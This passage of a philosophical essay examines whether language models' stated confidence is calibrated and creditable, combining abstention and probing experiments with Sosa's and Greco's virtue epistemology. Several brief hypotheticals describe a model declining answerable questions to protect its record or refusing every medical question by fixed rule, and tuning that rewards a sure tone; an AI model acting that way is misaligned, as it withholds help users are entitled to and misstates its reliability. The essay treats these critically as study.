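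The researchers also told Qwen's model to withhold its answers about contrast unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. It gave only 12.3% of its answers, mostly those with the largest gaps, and 99.95% of these were right. The researchers call this near-optimal because a simple cut-off on the gap would have selected almost the same answers. The model did rank its answers very well, but 91.2% of those it withheld were also right, so its cut-off was far too high for a 60% threshold.

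### Two signals that disagree

Answer probability and verbal confidence are related but far from interchangeable, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.43 in the four models of the abstention study. The table compares how well each separates right answers from wrong ones and how well each predicts whether the model will decline to answer. The prediction score runs from 0, which is no better than knowing the average rate, to 1. It includes the contribution of background facts such as difficulty, which score between 0.03 and 0.08 on their own.

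| Model | Right or wrong (AUROC), answer probability | Right or wrong (AUROC), verbal confidence | Declining, answer probability | Declining, verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Qwen | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Verbal confidence was little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, yet it predicted whether the model would decline to answer about as well as answer probability did. The two together predicted declining better than either alone. Kumaran and colleagues see these results as a sign that models have a second way of evaluating their own answers, which might help them detect errors, but the AUROCs are too low for it to be detecting many. A simpler reading is that verbal confidence mostly measures how ready the model is to commit to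 an answer, and only loosely how likely the answer is to be right.

Ghosh and colleagues found an even weaker connection in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained probes on the model's internal state before it answered to predict whether ten sampled answers would agree. The correlation between these predictions and raw verbal confidence was only 0.086. The correlation alone doesn't show which signal was less informative, but the probes' resolution was about 1.6 times that of verbal confidence. The probes therefore separated correct answers from incorrect ones better, even though they were trained to predict agreement rather than correctness.

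Their study also gives a reason to be cautious about probes. On factual questions, the probes became informative after only about 7% of the model's layers on average. But in nine of the 11 cases, a classifier that used only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at that depth, so the early signal may reflect the kind of question rather than anything the model has worked out. The probes outperformed the classifier in later layers.

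### Is calibration only a property of the outputs?

These experiments are evidence against the claim that nothing inside a model explains its calibration. In simple tasks, the scores behind a model's answers behave like a measure of evidence. The confidence it reports depends on a state that forms while it answers, and altering its internal state changes whether it answers. A fair die has nothing comparable, so a model's calibration, unlike the die's frequencies, is unlikely to be merely a property of its output distribution.

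However, most of this evidence is about discrimination, or how well the signals rank answers, and calibration also requires the right scale. The four tuned models in the abstention study had internal signals that ranked their answers, sometimes well, but the researchers had to apply temperatures between 4 and 29 before the models' answer probabilities matched their accuracy. Running the same experiments on base models, which are often calibrated without correction, would be more informative because it would show whether their internal signals have the right scale as well as the right order.

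The results also complicate the idea that a model has a credence in each proposition. If GPT-4o's answer probability is 90% and its verbal confidence is 60%, and both affect whether it answers, neither number is obviously its credence. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that both are partial readings of a richer internal state, which may not reduce to one number. People's stated confidence can also differ from what they would bet. But the results make Keeling and Street's worry about measurement more serious, because a researcher could be right that a model has something like degrees of confidence and still be wrong about every particular figure.

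The disagreement between these signals matters more to users than the philosophy does, because they normally see only the confidence a model puts into words. In these comparisons, that signal had the weakest connection to the truth. The gap between it and the other signals was small in the trivia experiments with Gemma and large in the abstention study, so its size seems to depend on the task and on how researchers ask.

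It may also depend on the model. Steering and probing require access to a model's internal state, so researchers mostly work with open models, which here had between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters. GPT-4o, the best-known model in the abstention study, is several generations old. Newer models' stated confidence may be more closely connected to their internal states, particularly if developers train them for this, but we can't know from these experiments whether it is. Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind was the lead author of three of these four experimental studies, so it would help if other groups repeated them.

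## Whether a model's confidence can be apt in Sosa's sense

Something inside a model can shape the confidence it reports without making that confidence an achievement. In his interview with Marshall, Sosa calls an attempt apt when it succeeds because of a relevant competence in whoever makes it. To be apt, a model's confidence would have to aim at something and hit it because of a competence. This extends Sosa's theory to a new kind of agent and to a state that comes in degrees.

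### What a model's confidence aims at

A person who answers a question usually intends to get it right. Sosa also recognises functional aims, which nobody has to intend, so a model can make an attempt in his sense without having intentions, provided it has a function.

A language model's aim might be to predict text, to be right, or to please the people who rate its answers. These aims usually favour the same answer. Most texts name the right capital of France, for example, and raters like right answers. But the aims can require different probabilities when a misconception is popular. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the texts that discuss whether bats are blind wrongly say that they are, and 80% of raters believe it. A model should then give "yes" a probability of 70% to predict text, 0% to be right, and 100% to please the raters, because "yes" will win most comparisons. A base model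 that settles on 70% achieves the first aim but not the other two.

One way to decide which aim a model has is to ask what its training selected for. Many philosophers hold that the function of a biological state is whatever explains why natural selection favoured it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of a perceptual state that helped toads catch more flies and therefore represents small, dark, moving objects. It argues that training is a form of artificial selection, which gives a model's weights the function of reducing the loss. It adds that models come to represent things like the position on a game board because doing so helps them predict.

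*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues more narrowly that a base model's only function is to predict words, because only the probability of the next word drives the changes to its weights during pretraining. RLHF can give a tuned model the task of answering truthfully, because it rejects some answers for what they mean. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports Coelho Mollo and Millière's similar suggestion that feedback on whether answers were true could give a model a function that involves the world.

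This view of base models seems too strict if a state's function depends on how that state usually helps. A model that predicts moves in a game does better if it tracks the board, because the players' moves depend on it. A model that predicts sentences about bats does better if it tracks what people say about bats. Pretraining therefore seems to give a model the function of tracking facts only where the text depends on the facts. Elsewhere, a model can perform its function and still miss the facts, just as a toad that snaps at a small, dark, inedible pellet has detected exactly what its perceptual state is for detecting.

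### Whether a text predictor attempts anything

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that all of a model's training is token prediction, so if the model intends anything, it intends to predict a hidden token. If that is right, a model whose confidence matches its accuracy has not succeeded in an attempt, because it was not trying to match them.

One reply, given in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), is that the pretraining objective does not limit what a finished system can do. Post-training changes the model's probabilities, and once a program connects the model to tools and feeds the results back, predicting the next token can become a way of choosing actions. This shows that a text predictor can be good at other things, but not that it aims at them.

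A better reply treats training as a form of selection. RLCR, a training method from Damani and colleagues, gave the highest average reward when the model's stated confidence equalled its chance of being right. No text supplied that number for the model to predict. If selection can create functions at all, this training gave the model's stated confidence the function of matching its accuracy.

Ordinary preference tuning is a less clear case. Reward models tend to favour high confidence whether the answer is good or bad, so the function of a tuned model's stated confidence may be partly to sound sure. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) also points out that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply their text and ratings, and that these people can distort the truth. Raters who believe that bats are blind, for example, would distort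 it. But a developer can also reward a model when its code runs correctly, which doesn't depend on a rater's opinion.

The reply has the odd consequence that two models could both report 70% confidence while only one was attempting to match its confidence to its accuracy, because only that model's training rewarded the match.

### Functional states and judgements

Sosa distinguishes functional beliefs from judgements. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* explains that functional beliefs include our unspoken sense of what is around us, which guides everyday behaviour. A judgement answers a question, and the person making it intends to answer correctly through competence. In *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, Sosa (2015) describes judgement as a "distinctive all-or-nothing conscious mental act".

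A model's confidence could be a candidate for aptness at the functional level if the model acquired a function in training, but nobody has shown that models make conscious judgements. The confidence may not have to be a belief to be apt. Littlejohn points out in *The Truth in Gnosticism* that on many views of perception, an experience can be accurate because of the perceiver's ability, although we don't call experiences knowledge. So a base model's confidence could be apt even if Hofweber and colleagues are right that base models have no beliefs.

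Sosa thinks a competent person assesses how likely she is to answer correctly before she commits to an answer, and that this assessment can be quick and subconscious. Confidence in one's own answer is an assessment of this kind. A confidence of 70% is not a judgement, even in people, because judgements are all-or-nothing.

### What makes a confidence accurate

A belief is accurate if it is true, but *Credal accuracy and knowledge* (2022) notes that philosophers have had difficulty defining a suitable measure of accuracy for credences.

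The base model is 70% confident that bats are blind, which is false. Suppose texts favour many other claims by about the same margin, and 70% of all these claims are true.

Konek, in *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability*, measures accuracy by closeness to the truth. On this distance reading, the model's 70% confidence in a false claim is a failure. Its Brier penalty is 0.49, compared with 0.25 for a noncommittal 50%. The model's confidence therefore can't be apt, however skilfully the model arrived at it. On a matching reading, which follows Tang's account of justified credence, the same confidence is a success because 70% of the claims with this much support are true. It can then be apt if a competence explains the match.

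The distance reading makes success depend partly on luck, but that alone is no objection, since a well-aimed arrow can also miss. A more serious problem is that it favours exaggeration. If a model gives all these claims 99% confidence, it gets closer to the truth whenever a claim is true, with a penalty of 0.0001 against 0.09 for the honest 70%. Sosa could deny that the exaggerated confidence is apt, because skill doesn't explain its accuracy. But the model that gives 70% would never fully succeed, because only 0% and 100% can match the truth exactly.

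The matching reading has trouble with a different kind of luck. In a case Konek adapts from Zagzebski, Mary sees a man who looks like her husband slouched in a chair and becomes highly confident that her husband is asleep in the living room. The man is her husband's brother, but her husband happens to be asleep in another chair, out of view, so her confidence is close to the truth only by luck. It still matches the frequency, because when Mary sees someone like that in her living room, it is nearly always her husband. On the matching reading, her confidence therefore counts as a success despite the luck.

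The published work closest to an account of apt credence is about probabilistic knowledge. Sarah Moss argues that credences can amount to knowledge, as beliefs can. In Konek's example, Amy phones the post office about a package and hears that it was probably delivered. If the receptionist is reliable, Amy seems to know that it was probably delivered, although she does not fully believe that it was. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* explains that, on Moss's view, the probability is part of the content of Amy's thought rather than how strongly she holds a simpler thought. Lennertz (2025) defends the related view that a credence of 50% is fundamentally a belief that something is 50% probable.

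On views like these, 70% confidence in a falsehood could be correct, because a false claim can be 70% probable. But that probability can't be the claim's chance of being true. Konek points out that Amy knows the package has either arrived or not, so the chance that it arrived is already 0 or 1. The facts about bats are just as settled. The probability could instead be the share of claims with similar support that are true, but that leads back to the matching reading.

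I think the two readings stop competing once we separate an answer from the confidence attached to it.

The answer "Bats are blind" is false, but the 70% confidence attached to it succeeds in its own aim, which is to match how often such answers are true. Mary likewise made a good estimate, although her belief was true by luck. The drawback is that apt confidence is no longer knowledge of the fact in question, as apt belief is for Sosa. That seems acceptable for calibration, because a user who reads "70%" mainly needs to know how much checking the answer deserves.

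### Accurate because of the competence

Aptness requires more than a reliable match. Konek imagines an election forecaster who can't read polls, but whose secret benefactor pays voters to make her forecasts come true. Her confidence is accurate and could not easily have been inaccurate, but not because of any skill of hers. A skilled person can also be inaccurate. For example, a doctor who can only talk to a patient through a locked door will spread her confidence over several illnesses, most of which the patient doesn't have.

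Konek therefore holds that a credence shows cognitive ability to the extent that the evidence, rather than other factors, explains its accuracy. He compares this to a Mars rover that can't see the ground until it drops its heat shield. If its guidance program is skilled, the rover is about as likely to land near its target whether it is directly above the site or half a mile to the north when the shield drops. Its starting position then doesn't explain its success. Konek measures success by closeness to the truth, but we can test matching in a similar way, by changing something that isn't evidence and seeing whether the match holds.

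A model whose training text contained 80 of the 100 questions in a biology exam, with the answers, might get those 80 right and 10 of the 20 new ones. If it gives every answer 90% confidence, its ECE is zero. But on an exam with no leaked questions, it would get half the answers right and be overconfident by 40 points. Its confidence matched its accuracy on the first exam because of the leak, so the confidence isn't apt. Another model with the same training gives 100% confidence to the answers it remembers and 50% to the others. It would be calibrated on both exams, and its confidence manifests a competence at telling what it remembers from what it doesn't.

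Buhr and colleagues observe that whether a performance counts as apt depends heavily on how we describe it. The 80 right answers are themselves apt if we describe them as recall, but if we describe them as biology, they are no better than those of a student who memorized the answer key.

A model that repeats the base rate has a weaker claim to apt confidence. Suppose it reports 60% after every answer and is right 60% of the time. If the 60% came from a stock phrase in its training examples, the match between confidence and accuracy is luck. If the model learned its own average, the match manifests a competence, but a limited one, because nothing about the particular answer affects the number. Littlejohn describes a child who sees every dog as dangerous. When the child meets a fluffy dog that is dangerous, the experience is accurate but not apt, because the wrong features triggered it. The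 constant 60% has the same defect when it is treated as an assessment of a single answer.

Most people seem to share this reluctance to credit base rates. *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?* found that participants were more willing to attribute knowledge when the probabilistic evidence was specific to the case, and suggests that people distrust conclusions about an individual based on its group. This distrust may be a bias rather than an insight into knowledge, so it only weakly supports the reluctance.

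A model has the best claim to aptness if its confidence shifts with the evidence by the right amount. Konek compares two doctors, Betsy and Jim, who have the same inconclusive information about a patient with chest pain. Jim also has a hunch that the cause is hyperventilation. The table gives invented figures for each doctor's confidence that hyperventilation is the cause, assuming that the only alternative is a heart attack.

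| Doctor | Before the test | After a result favouring hyperventilation 4 to 1 | After a result favouring a heart attack 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betsy | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Jim | 90% | 97% | 69% |

If the patient is hyperventilating and the test indicates this, Jim ends up closer to the truth. But his accuracy depends heavily on his hunch, and he would still have favoured hyperventilation if the test had indicated a heart attack. An overconfident model is in much the same position.

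Experiments on real models give mixed results. Kadavath and colleagues' model responded to evidence when an article in the prompt made it more confident that it knew the answer to a question about a rodeo hall of fame. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tuned models became more confident in answers that were presented as their own, but that presentation isn't evidence that an answer is correct. If such a shift happens to bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy, the improvement isn't apt.

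### Diana's choice of shots

An archer in competition has to shoot when her turn comes, but Sosa's huntress Diana can wait for a better target, so her competence includes choosing her shots. She should take fewer risks with her last arrow than with a full quiver. If she takes a long shot in the dark while drunk, she has chosen badly even if she hits her prey through superb skill.

For Sosa, animal knowledge is apt belief, and reflective knowledge also requires a competent grasp of the fact that one's belief is apt. A performance is fully apt when this kind of grasp guides it, as in his example of Diana, who shoots because she has competently judged that her skill will be enough. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes this layered account as particularly useful for thinking about artificial agents.

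Confidence belongs mainly to the higher level, as Sosa's example of an eye test shows. A patient is unsure of the smallest letters but, without knowing it, reads them correctly every year. Carter, in *Sosa on Knowledge, Judgment and Guessing*, reports that Sosa counts these guesses as a low grade of animal knowledge. Sosa adds that therapy to raise the patient's confidence would not improve her knowledge and might make her position worse. She lacks a good reason to think she is reliable at that row. Preference tuning that makes a model surer of all its answers resembles the therapy, but confidence that tracks accuracy from row to row would supply the reason the patient lacks.

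Carter denies that the patient has even animal knowledge, because her doubts about her own reliability count against her answers. If Carter is right, underconfidence can also prevent knowledge, as it would in a reliable model that gave its answers only 30% confidence. It is also unclear whether such a patient should answer at all. Littlejohn, in *Knowledge, justification, belief, and suspension*, argues that plausible principles about judging and suspending judgement are hard to reconcile with apt beliefs that a thinker can't competently judge she is able to form.

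A model can also be right about its chances without being able to tell when to trust its estimate. Sosa (2010), in *Replies to My Critics*, imagines someone looking at a red surface in good light, while a hidden joker could just as easily have shown him a white surface in red light. He has animal knowledge that the surface is red, but not reflective knowledge, because he would have trusted his eyes just as much in red light. A model whose 90% confidence is accurate in medicine but far too high in law, and which has no way to detect the difference, is in the same position when it answers a medical question. Sosa later granted reflective knowledge in some similar cases, arguing that people may take certain normal conditions for granted. That argument is harder to apply to a model whose calibration is known to vary by subject.

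In *Computing Machinery and Knowledge*, an early application of Sosa's theory to AI, Anneborg (2020) grants machines only animal knowledge. Anneborg's example is a self-driving car that can drive skillfully, check its own condition and adapt to the road. If a passenger told it to drive home, it would try without considering whether conditions were too dangerous. Anneborg concludes that full aptness seems to require consciousness. Sosa's requirement is weaker in one respect, because he allows a modest kind of reflective knowledge in which people assess their own competence subconsciously. A model that declines a question because its chances of answering correctly are poor does something Anneborg's car could not.

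Sosa's standard is to make an attempt if and only if it would be apt, so declining is not enough to meet it. An archer can fall short by shooting when she is likely to miss or by holding back when she would have hit. If she shot only at targets a foot away, she would be extremely reliable, but Sosa calls this "an unimpressive competence". Holding back must also be a response to the risk, so a model that refuses every medical question because of a fixed rule has not suspended judgement in Sosa's sense.

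By this standard, the models in the abstention experiments chose which questions to answer, but not well. GPT-4o declined more than half the questions. Assuming it would have given the same answers as when it was required to answer, it would have got about 60% of those right, compared with 69% of the ones it answered. Gemma relied on a signal that barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Neither model assessed its risks well enough for full aptness, though newer models may do better.

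How much risk is acceptable also depends on the activity. Sosa thinks hunting and tennis have their own standards of risk, while a quiz show has none, so a contestant can guess freely. For everyday knowledge, he thinks people share a minimum standard that comes from human evolution and lets them rely on what strangers tell them. Models have no such shared standard, and their users differ widely in how much risk they accept. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions, which would give each task its own standard.

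*Aiming at Aptness* (2019) objects that aiming at one's own aptness is too self-directed and closer to vice than to virtue. This is a reasonable worry about a model that declines hard questions to protect its record when an answer with a 60% chance of being right would have helped the user. But a model that can report its confidence accurately can give the answer, state that its confidence is 60%, and let the user decide whether to rely on it.

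## Who deserves credit for a calibrated answer

Suppose a base model answers questions about French rivers with 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right. This match has many causes. Writers supplied the facts, engineers chose a loss function that rewards accurate probabilities, and the network computed them. A tuned model's calibration also depends on the people who rated its responses. Greco's theory of knowledge is about people's beliefs, but extending it to a model's confidence offers a way to decide whether the model's ability matters enough to its success for the model to deserve credit.

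### When ability explains success

Greco sets three conditions for knowledge. The belief must come from dispositions the person shows when trying to believe the truth, those dispositions must make the person reliable, and the person must believe the truth because of that reliability. Every true belief has many causes, so for the third condition Greco needs a reason to single out the believer's ability.

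Greco draws on Joel Feinberg's account of blame. If we say that a fire started because of someone's negligence, we mean that negligence was an especially important, or salient, cause, not that it was the only one. A cause can be salient because it is abnormal. Sparks explain a fire in most places, but not in a welding shop, where sparks fly all the time. Salience also depends on our interests. When New York's crime rate fell, the police credited good policing, the mayor credited social policy, and the mayor's opponents credited the economy. Greco denies that this makes salience merely subjective, since it depends on what is in fact normal and what our interests actually are.

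Greco argues that a person's ability is normally the salient part of the explanation for why they are right, because people who share information care about who is dependable. But something unusual can be more salient. In an example from Bertrand Russell, a man reads the correct time from a watch that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. He reads it as sensibly as anyone would, but a coincidence explains why he is right. Luck in obtaining the evidence, however, doesn't take away credit. If a coincidence reminds a detective of a neglected clue, she still deserves credit for solving the case.

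Someone who drops a rubbish bag down a chute knows a few minutes later that it is in the basement, although it could have got stuck. Someone with a ten-million-to-one lottery ticket doesn't know that she will lose, although her evidence is also excellent. Greco explains the difference by saying that chance is salient in the lottery case. But if she worked out the odds and so is 99.99999% confident of losing, it is no accident that her confidence matches them. A model could likewise deserve credit for having 70% confidence in an answer, but much less credit for the answer being true.

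### How much ability is enough

If Greco's condition requires ability to be the most important cause, people seem to know very little of what they learn from other people or instruments, because the speaker or instrument often matters more. If it requires only that ability be an important cause, it is too weak, since the man with the stopped watch also used his abilities. *Virtue Epistemology and Explanatory Salience* (2018) uses several kinds of counterexample to argue that salience can't explain what it means to succeed through ability.

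In *The Cake Theory of Credit*, Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio compare the usual view of credit to dividing a cake, where a bigger slice for luck leaves a smaller one for ability. They point out that this view requires a common measure of how much each cause contributed, and that philosophers of science doubt there is one.

Even with an exact common measure, there is no single correct way to divide credit for calibration between a model and the engineer who corrects its confidence. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.175, like the overconfident forecaster in the earlier example. An engineer who corrects its numbers can lower this to 0.15, while always reporting the average would score 0.24. Together, the model and the engineer improve on the average by 0.09. If we count the model's contribution first, the model gets 0.065 and the engineer gets 0.025. If we count the engineer's first, the engineer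 gets nothing and the model gets all 0.09, because correcting the confidence of a model that can't sort its answers only produces the average.

Greco later stopped trying to measure how important the ability is. In *A (Different) Virtue Epistemology* (2012), he requires that the ability contribute to the belief's truth in a way that would regularly serve people's informational needs. This requirement draws on Edward Craig's idea that we have a concept of knowledge in order to identify good informants. The stopped watch fails because nobody could regularly rely on it. Greco also limits the relevant circumstances to those that matter in practice. Someone who has to fetch a shovel from a barn on a working farm can know which building is the barn, even if there are fake barns nearby that they will never visit.

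The revised condition suits calibration better than the original. People who use a model need to know which answers to check. Calibration within each subject will regularly meet that need, but an overall match between confidence and accuracy won't if it arises only because the model's overconfidence in law happens to cancel its underconfidence in medicine. The revision also gives a reason to test a model on the questions its users are likely to ask.

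### Truetemp

Reliability alone doesn't show that an ability is a person's own. To make this point, Keith Lehrer imagines a man called Truetemp. Without Truetemp's knowledge, an experimental surgeon implants a small device in his head that measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, although a reliable process produced his belief.

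Greco answers that a reliable process must be part of the person's stable cognitive character. Palermos, in *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration*, explains this requirement with two of Greco's other examples. One person has a brain lesion that reliably causes him to believe he has a brain lesion, but the process is too strange to fit with the rest of his thinking. A careless mathematics student picks the right algorithm on a whim and could just as easily have picked a wrong one, so her process is too fleeting. Greco describes integration as "cooperative interaction" with the rest of the cognitive system. For example, a person may trust a clear view of a cat on the couch but wait for more evidence after glimpsing what might be a mouse. She is sensitive to how reliable each experience is, even if she has no beliefs about that.

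Palermos concludes that people need no explicit reasons to trust a process, provided they would notice if something were wrong with it. In *System Reliabilism and Basic Beliefs* (2021), he requires basic beliefs to be "undefeated while being defeasible", which means that the person has no reason to doubt them but could come to have one. Truetemp's other beliefs and senses play no part in checking the device, so its reliability doesn't count as his own.

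Other explanations of the case are less convincing. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* argues that Truetemp lacks a skill because he never practised detecting the temperature, as an archer practises shooting. But reliabilists count eyesight as a virtue, and people don't need to practise seeing. Bayer (2014), in *Belief Ownership without Authorship*, discusses a condition that Greco and Daniel Breyer added in 2008, that people must have taken responsibility for the mechanism behind a belief, which includes recognising themselves as the source of their beliefs. Bayer imagines that Truetemp discovers the device, learns that it is reliable and takes responsibility for it, and that scientists then erase his memory of the discovery. He still meets the condition, because it concerns his past, but his beliefs seem no more justified than before. It would be hard to say when a model had taken responsibility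 for anything, but the condition may not be needed.

Easy access to a device isn't enough for integration either. The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that a notebook or gadget can be part of a person's thinking if it is reliably available and the person normally uses it and trusts its information more or less automatically. Carter and Kallestrup, in *Varieties of Cognitive Integration*, note that Truetemp's device arguably meets these conditions, even though it is "disintegrated" from his psychology. They argue that knowledge requires a more demanding kind of integration.

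There are also reasons not to rely too much on the Truetemp example. *The instability of philosophical intuitions* (Swain, Alexander and Weinberg, 2008) found that people's verdicts on it depended on whether they had read other cases first, and which ones. *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties* (Beebe, 2004) looked at studies of real people who had gained new senses, which required a long and difficult adaptation that reorganised their neural circuitry. Beebe argues that Truetemp would have needed the same adaptation, and finds that readers who realise this no longer consider his beliefs unjustified.

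### A thermometer, a base model and a corrected model

The integration condition separates three systems whose outputs might all match the facts equally well.

| System | Source of the match | Can the rest of the system correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | The maker's scale | No, there is nothing else to correct it |
| Base model | Training of the whole network | To some extent |
| Tuned model with one fitted number | The network's ranking and an engineer's correction | Only the ranking |

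A thermometer hanging above a radiator gives a poor reading of the room's temperature and has no way to discount it. Speaking the temperature aloud wouldn't change this. But a thermometer differs from Truetemp because it has no other abilities for the reading to bypass.

In a base model, training adjusts all the weights together, and the same computation produces both the answer and its probability, so the network does not have to accept a separate device's output. The confidence can also respond to other information, at least with some extra training, as it did when Kadavath and colleagues added an article to the rodeo question. Researchers could test this integration further by telling the model that the article comes from an unreliable source and checking whether its confidence falls by the right amount. A model whose confidence did not change would be closer to Truetemp, however good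 its calibration on ordinary questions.

The tuned model corrected by temperature scaling most resembles Truetemp. The engineer's number rescales the network's scores only after the network has computed them. If the questions move to a subject where that number is wrong, nothing in the network can detect the error or change the number. Building the correction into the output weights doesn't weaken the resemblance, since Truetemp's device is also inside his head.

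The resemblance is only partial, though, because Truetemp's device supplies all his information about the temperature, while the engineer's number only rescales the confidence the model already has. A closer comparison would be a man who can feel which of two rooms is warmer but greatly overestimates the temperature of both. If a surgeon implanted a device that corrected his estimates, he would deserve credit for ranking the rooms but not for getting the degrees right. Likewise, the model deserves credit for its discrimination, and the engineer for most of the calibration. A chatbot would fully match Truetemp's case if it displayed a confidence number from a separate predictor and its own network played no part in producing or checking that number.

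A correction is therefore foreign to a model if it does not work together with the rest of the network. Being designed by engineers does not make it foreign, since engineers designed the pretraining too. If developers kept training the network with the correction in place, the other weights could adapt to it, much as Beebe's subjects adapted to their new senses. RLCR goes further by training the model itself to state accurate confidence, so its result is closer to an integrated ability than to an implant.

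### Four claimants

It is more useful to ask why confidence matches accuracy in one case but not in another, or why the two match at different levels in different cases, than to ask who is responsible for calibration in general. A model needs text, a loss and a network to be calibrated at all, so the general question doesn't help much in assigning credit.

| Difference to explain | What stays the same | Best explanation |
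|---|---|---|
| A base model is rightly 90% confident on one kind of question and 30% on another | Training text, loss, weights | The model's ability to tell the questions apart |
| Two base models of the same size are confident on different questions | Size and loss | The authors, through what each model learned |
| A base model is calibrated and its preference-tuned version is overconfident | Pretraining | The later training and those who designed it |
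| A tuned model becomes calibrated after an engineer fits one number | The network | The engineer |

The people who wrote the training text have the strongest claim to credit for true answers. Their claim to credit for the calibration is weaker, because people who write about the Loire, for example, seldom record how likely a language model is to answer questions about it correctly. They still have some claim, because if 70% of texts give one answer and the model is therefore 70% confident in it, its calibration depends partly on how often such majorities are right.

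The engineers' claim to credit rests on their choice of a proper scoring rule, which explains why base models in general tend towards calibration. It doesn't explain differences between networks trained with the same loss. In Nakkiran and colleagues' self-prediction experiment, the smallest model was among the worst calibrated when it answered in sentences. The larger models were trained with the same loss, so the difference must lie in what each network could learn from it.

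Raters are more open to blame than to credit, but they deserve less blame than one might think. In preference collapse, the training method, not the raters' choices, exaggerates their preferences. Raters are more at fault when they reward a confident tone regardless of accuracy, but developers still decide how to use the ratings.

Tuning can destroy a base model's calibration, but that is no reason to deny the model credit for having been calibrated. The trainers caused the loss by changing an ability the model already had. Similarly, if a surgeon damages a patient's retina, the surgeon caused her to see badly, but it doesn't follow that surgeons caused her to see well before. We would have a reason to deny the model credit if the trainers had supplied the right confidence for each answer, as someone with the answer key could.

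Greco's original theory makes credit depend on who is asking. An engineer who wants to improve the next model will find the training method salient, while a user choosing between two finished models will find the models' abilities salient. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio find it hard to accept that moral praise depends on context in this way. This dependence is less troubling for models, since the engineer and the user are explaining different things and both explanations can be correct.

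### Learning from other people's text

Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection to Greco concerns learning from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her example of Morris, who arrives at the train station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the city well and tells him that it is two blocks east. Morris believes him without hesitation, and seems to know where the tower is. But the passer-by's knowledge almost entirely explains why Morris is right, so Morris deserves little credit. If knowledge requires credit, he doesn't know where the tower is.

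A language model looks like an extreme version of Morris, since it learned nearly everything from what people wrote. There are several replies on his behalf:

- Sosa gives Morris partial credit and attributes most of the success to a competence shared by the people who passed the information on. A quarterback's touchdown pass shows his own competence, but it shows the team's more fully.
- Greco replied in 2007 that several people can deserve credit for a cooperative success, including those who contributed less. In 2020 he described the passing on of knowledge as a joint achievement of speaker and hearer.
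- Wayne Riggs doubts that Morris knows. If someone asked Morris for directions a few minutes later, he would be wrong simply to assert that the tower is two blocks away.

Sosa's reply fits language models best. Greco's joint achievement requires a speaker and a hearer who cooperate, and most people whose writing ended up in training data weren't trying to tell a model anything. Sosa's shared competence doesn't require such cooperation, because a person can contribute to what a community knows without meaning to help any particular learner.

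Lackey thinks these replies fail. She argues that a notion of credit strong enough to exclude lucky cases like the stopped watch also excludes much of what people learn from others, while one weak enough to include Morris also includes the lucky cases. If she is right, Greco's condition has a problem that isn't specific to models. Dependence on other people's text can't disqualify a model from credit unless it also disqualifies people from credit for most of what they know about history, geography and medicine.

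Her objection is also weaker against calibrated confidence than against true answers. Suppose Morris asks ten people, seven of whom point east, and he becomes 70% confident that the tower is to the east. Nobody gave him that figure; he reached it by asking several people and counting, though its accuracy still depends on how well people in Chicago know their city. He contributes more if he also notices that the three who disagreed were carrying suitcases, and raises his confidence because they are probably visitors. A model that weighs conflicting texts, or recognises that it is likely to make mistakes on a question, does more than Morris did in Lackey's story.

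Lackey's second objection is about innate knowledge. If natural selection had given people a true belief from birth, it would be the salient cause of their being right, and they would deserve no credit. Training could play the same role for a model. The comparison seems fair for a memorised answer, because training put the answer there more or less directly. It is a poor one for confidence on a new question, which the model has to compute using an ability it gained in training. Similarly, people have good eyes because of natural selection, but it is their eyesight that explains why they see a cup on the table.

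### Credit without praise

Credit can mean that a success is attributable to someone, or that the person deserves praise for it. Riggs argues that knowledge requires credit only in the first sense, and that Lackey wrongly assumes in her objections that the knower must deserve praise. In Sosa's example of a perfect murder, which Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio quote, the shot is attributable to the killer's skill as a marksman, but he deserves no praise for the crime. Greco connects the two senses more closely. He treats praise as positive credit, and holds that people earn it when an action reveals their character, as Griffey's catch reveals his athletic ability.

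Work that applies virtue epistemology to AI divides along similar lines. Van Eyghen treats virtue as a matter of behaviour, which makes it fairly easy to attribute virtues to algorithms, and claims that they could exceed people in some. Anneborg likewise allows machines only the animal knowledge that comes from first-order competence. One of the definitions of knowledge that Fierro and colleagues adapted for language models is much stricter, because it requires a truthful motive as well as a true belief. A model whose calibration came entirely from its own weights would still not meet this definition if it had no motives, or if training had given it only the aim of predicting text.

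Greco's first condition falls somewhere between these views, since it mentions what a person does when trying to believe the truth. A model could meet a weaker version of it if training gave the model's confidence the function of matching its accuracy. That would be enough to attribute a calibrated answer to the model's ability, but it would be a weak reason to praise the model. People praise each other partly to encourage effort and recognise good character, and no one has shown that a model makes an effort to be calibrated. The engineers who chose the training method and checked that it worked are much better candidates for praise.

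Knowing where a model's calibration comes from is useful even if nobody is praised for it. A user has reason to expect confidence to match accuracy on new questions of the same kind if the match comes from an ability of the model, whereas a match that comes from a number set by an engineer may last only as long as the questions resemble those used to fit it. Attribution is also separate from blame when a model fails. If a medical chatbot is 95% confident in a dangerous answer because of how its network assesses answers, the error is attributable to the model, but the company that tuned it, tested it and offered it to patients is still the one to blame.
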